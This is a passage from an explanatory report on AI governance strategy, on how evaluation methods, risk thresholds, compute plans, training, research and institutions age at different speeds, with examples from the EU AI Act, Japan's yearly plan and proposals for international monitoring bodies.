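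Some governments want an international body for part of this work. Finland and Norway lead an initiative for a body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed it. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. Such a body could give every government the same evidence at the same time, which would help small countries most, but each government would still have to decide when to change its own rules.

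### Which parts of a strategy age quickly

The four proposals suit different parts of a strategy, because those parts go out of date at very different speeds.

| Part of an AI strategy | Roughly how long it lasts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | About a year | METR's test reached its limit 14 months after its introduction |
| Risk thresholds | One to two years | CCIA called the EU's figure outdated 15 months after the Act took effect |
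| Rules on deploying AI | One to three years | The EU had to add two bans within two years |
| Computing power | Amounts a few years, sites and power supply much longer | Britain's need grew sharply between its 2021 and 2025 plans, but new capacity takes years to build |
| Training | Five years or more | A doctorate takes several years, and students choose it by the jobs they expect afterwards |
| Basic research | A decade or more | Japan's Nobel prizes of 2025 rewarded work that began in the 1990s |
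| Institutions | A decade or more | EU countries were still appointing authorities almost two years after the Act took effect |

The lifetimes in the upper rows come from a few cases, and the CCIA's complaint is the opinion of an interested party. The order of the rows is more reliable than the numbers, because evaluation methods and thresholds refer directly to what models can do, while universities and regulators mostly need stable funding and staff.

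Japan, which rewrites its AI plan every year, accepts much of this division. In July 2026 its Cabinet Office described its policy approach as a "perpetual beta", a term for software that developers never treat as finished. The same plan gave even more weight to computing power, electricity, skilled people, data and institutions than to developing models, and a government can't build any of those five in the six months between two versions.

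Plans for computing power need both frequent revision and stability. The amount a country needs can change within a year or two, but a government that cancels a half-planned supercomputer loses time it can't recover. Ministers can raise the target often, as long as they leave existing projects alone.

If AI systems take over more research, a government may have to rethink sooner than the table suggests which scientists to train and which fields to fund. But a university still needs several years to train people in a new field, so rewriting the programme every year would interrupt courses before anyone had finished them.

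The EU's difficulties came partly from using a slow process to regulate a fast-moving technology. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the law will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Parliament and the Council had to add a chapter on general-purpose models during that process. The EU let the Commission adjust the computing threshold by itself, but wrote the start dates for high-risk systems into the law before the standards they depended on existed. When the standards were late, the EU's only remedy was to reopen the whole Act.
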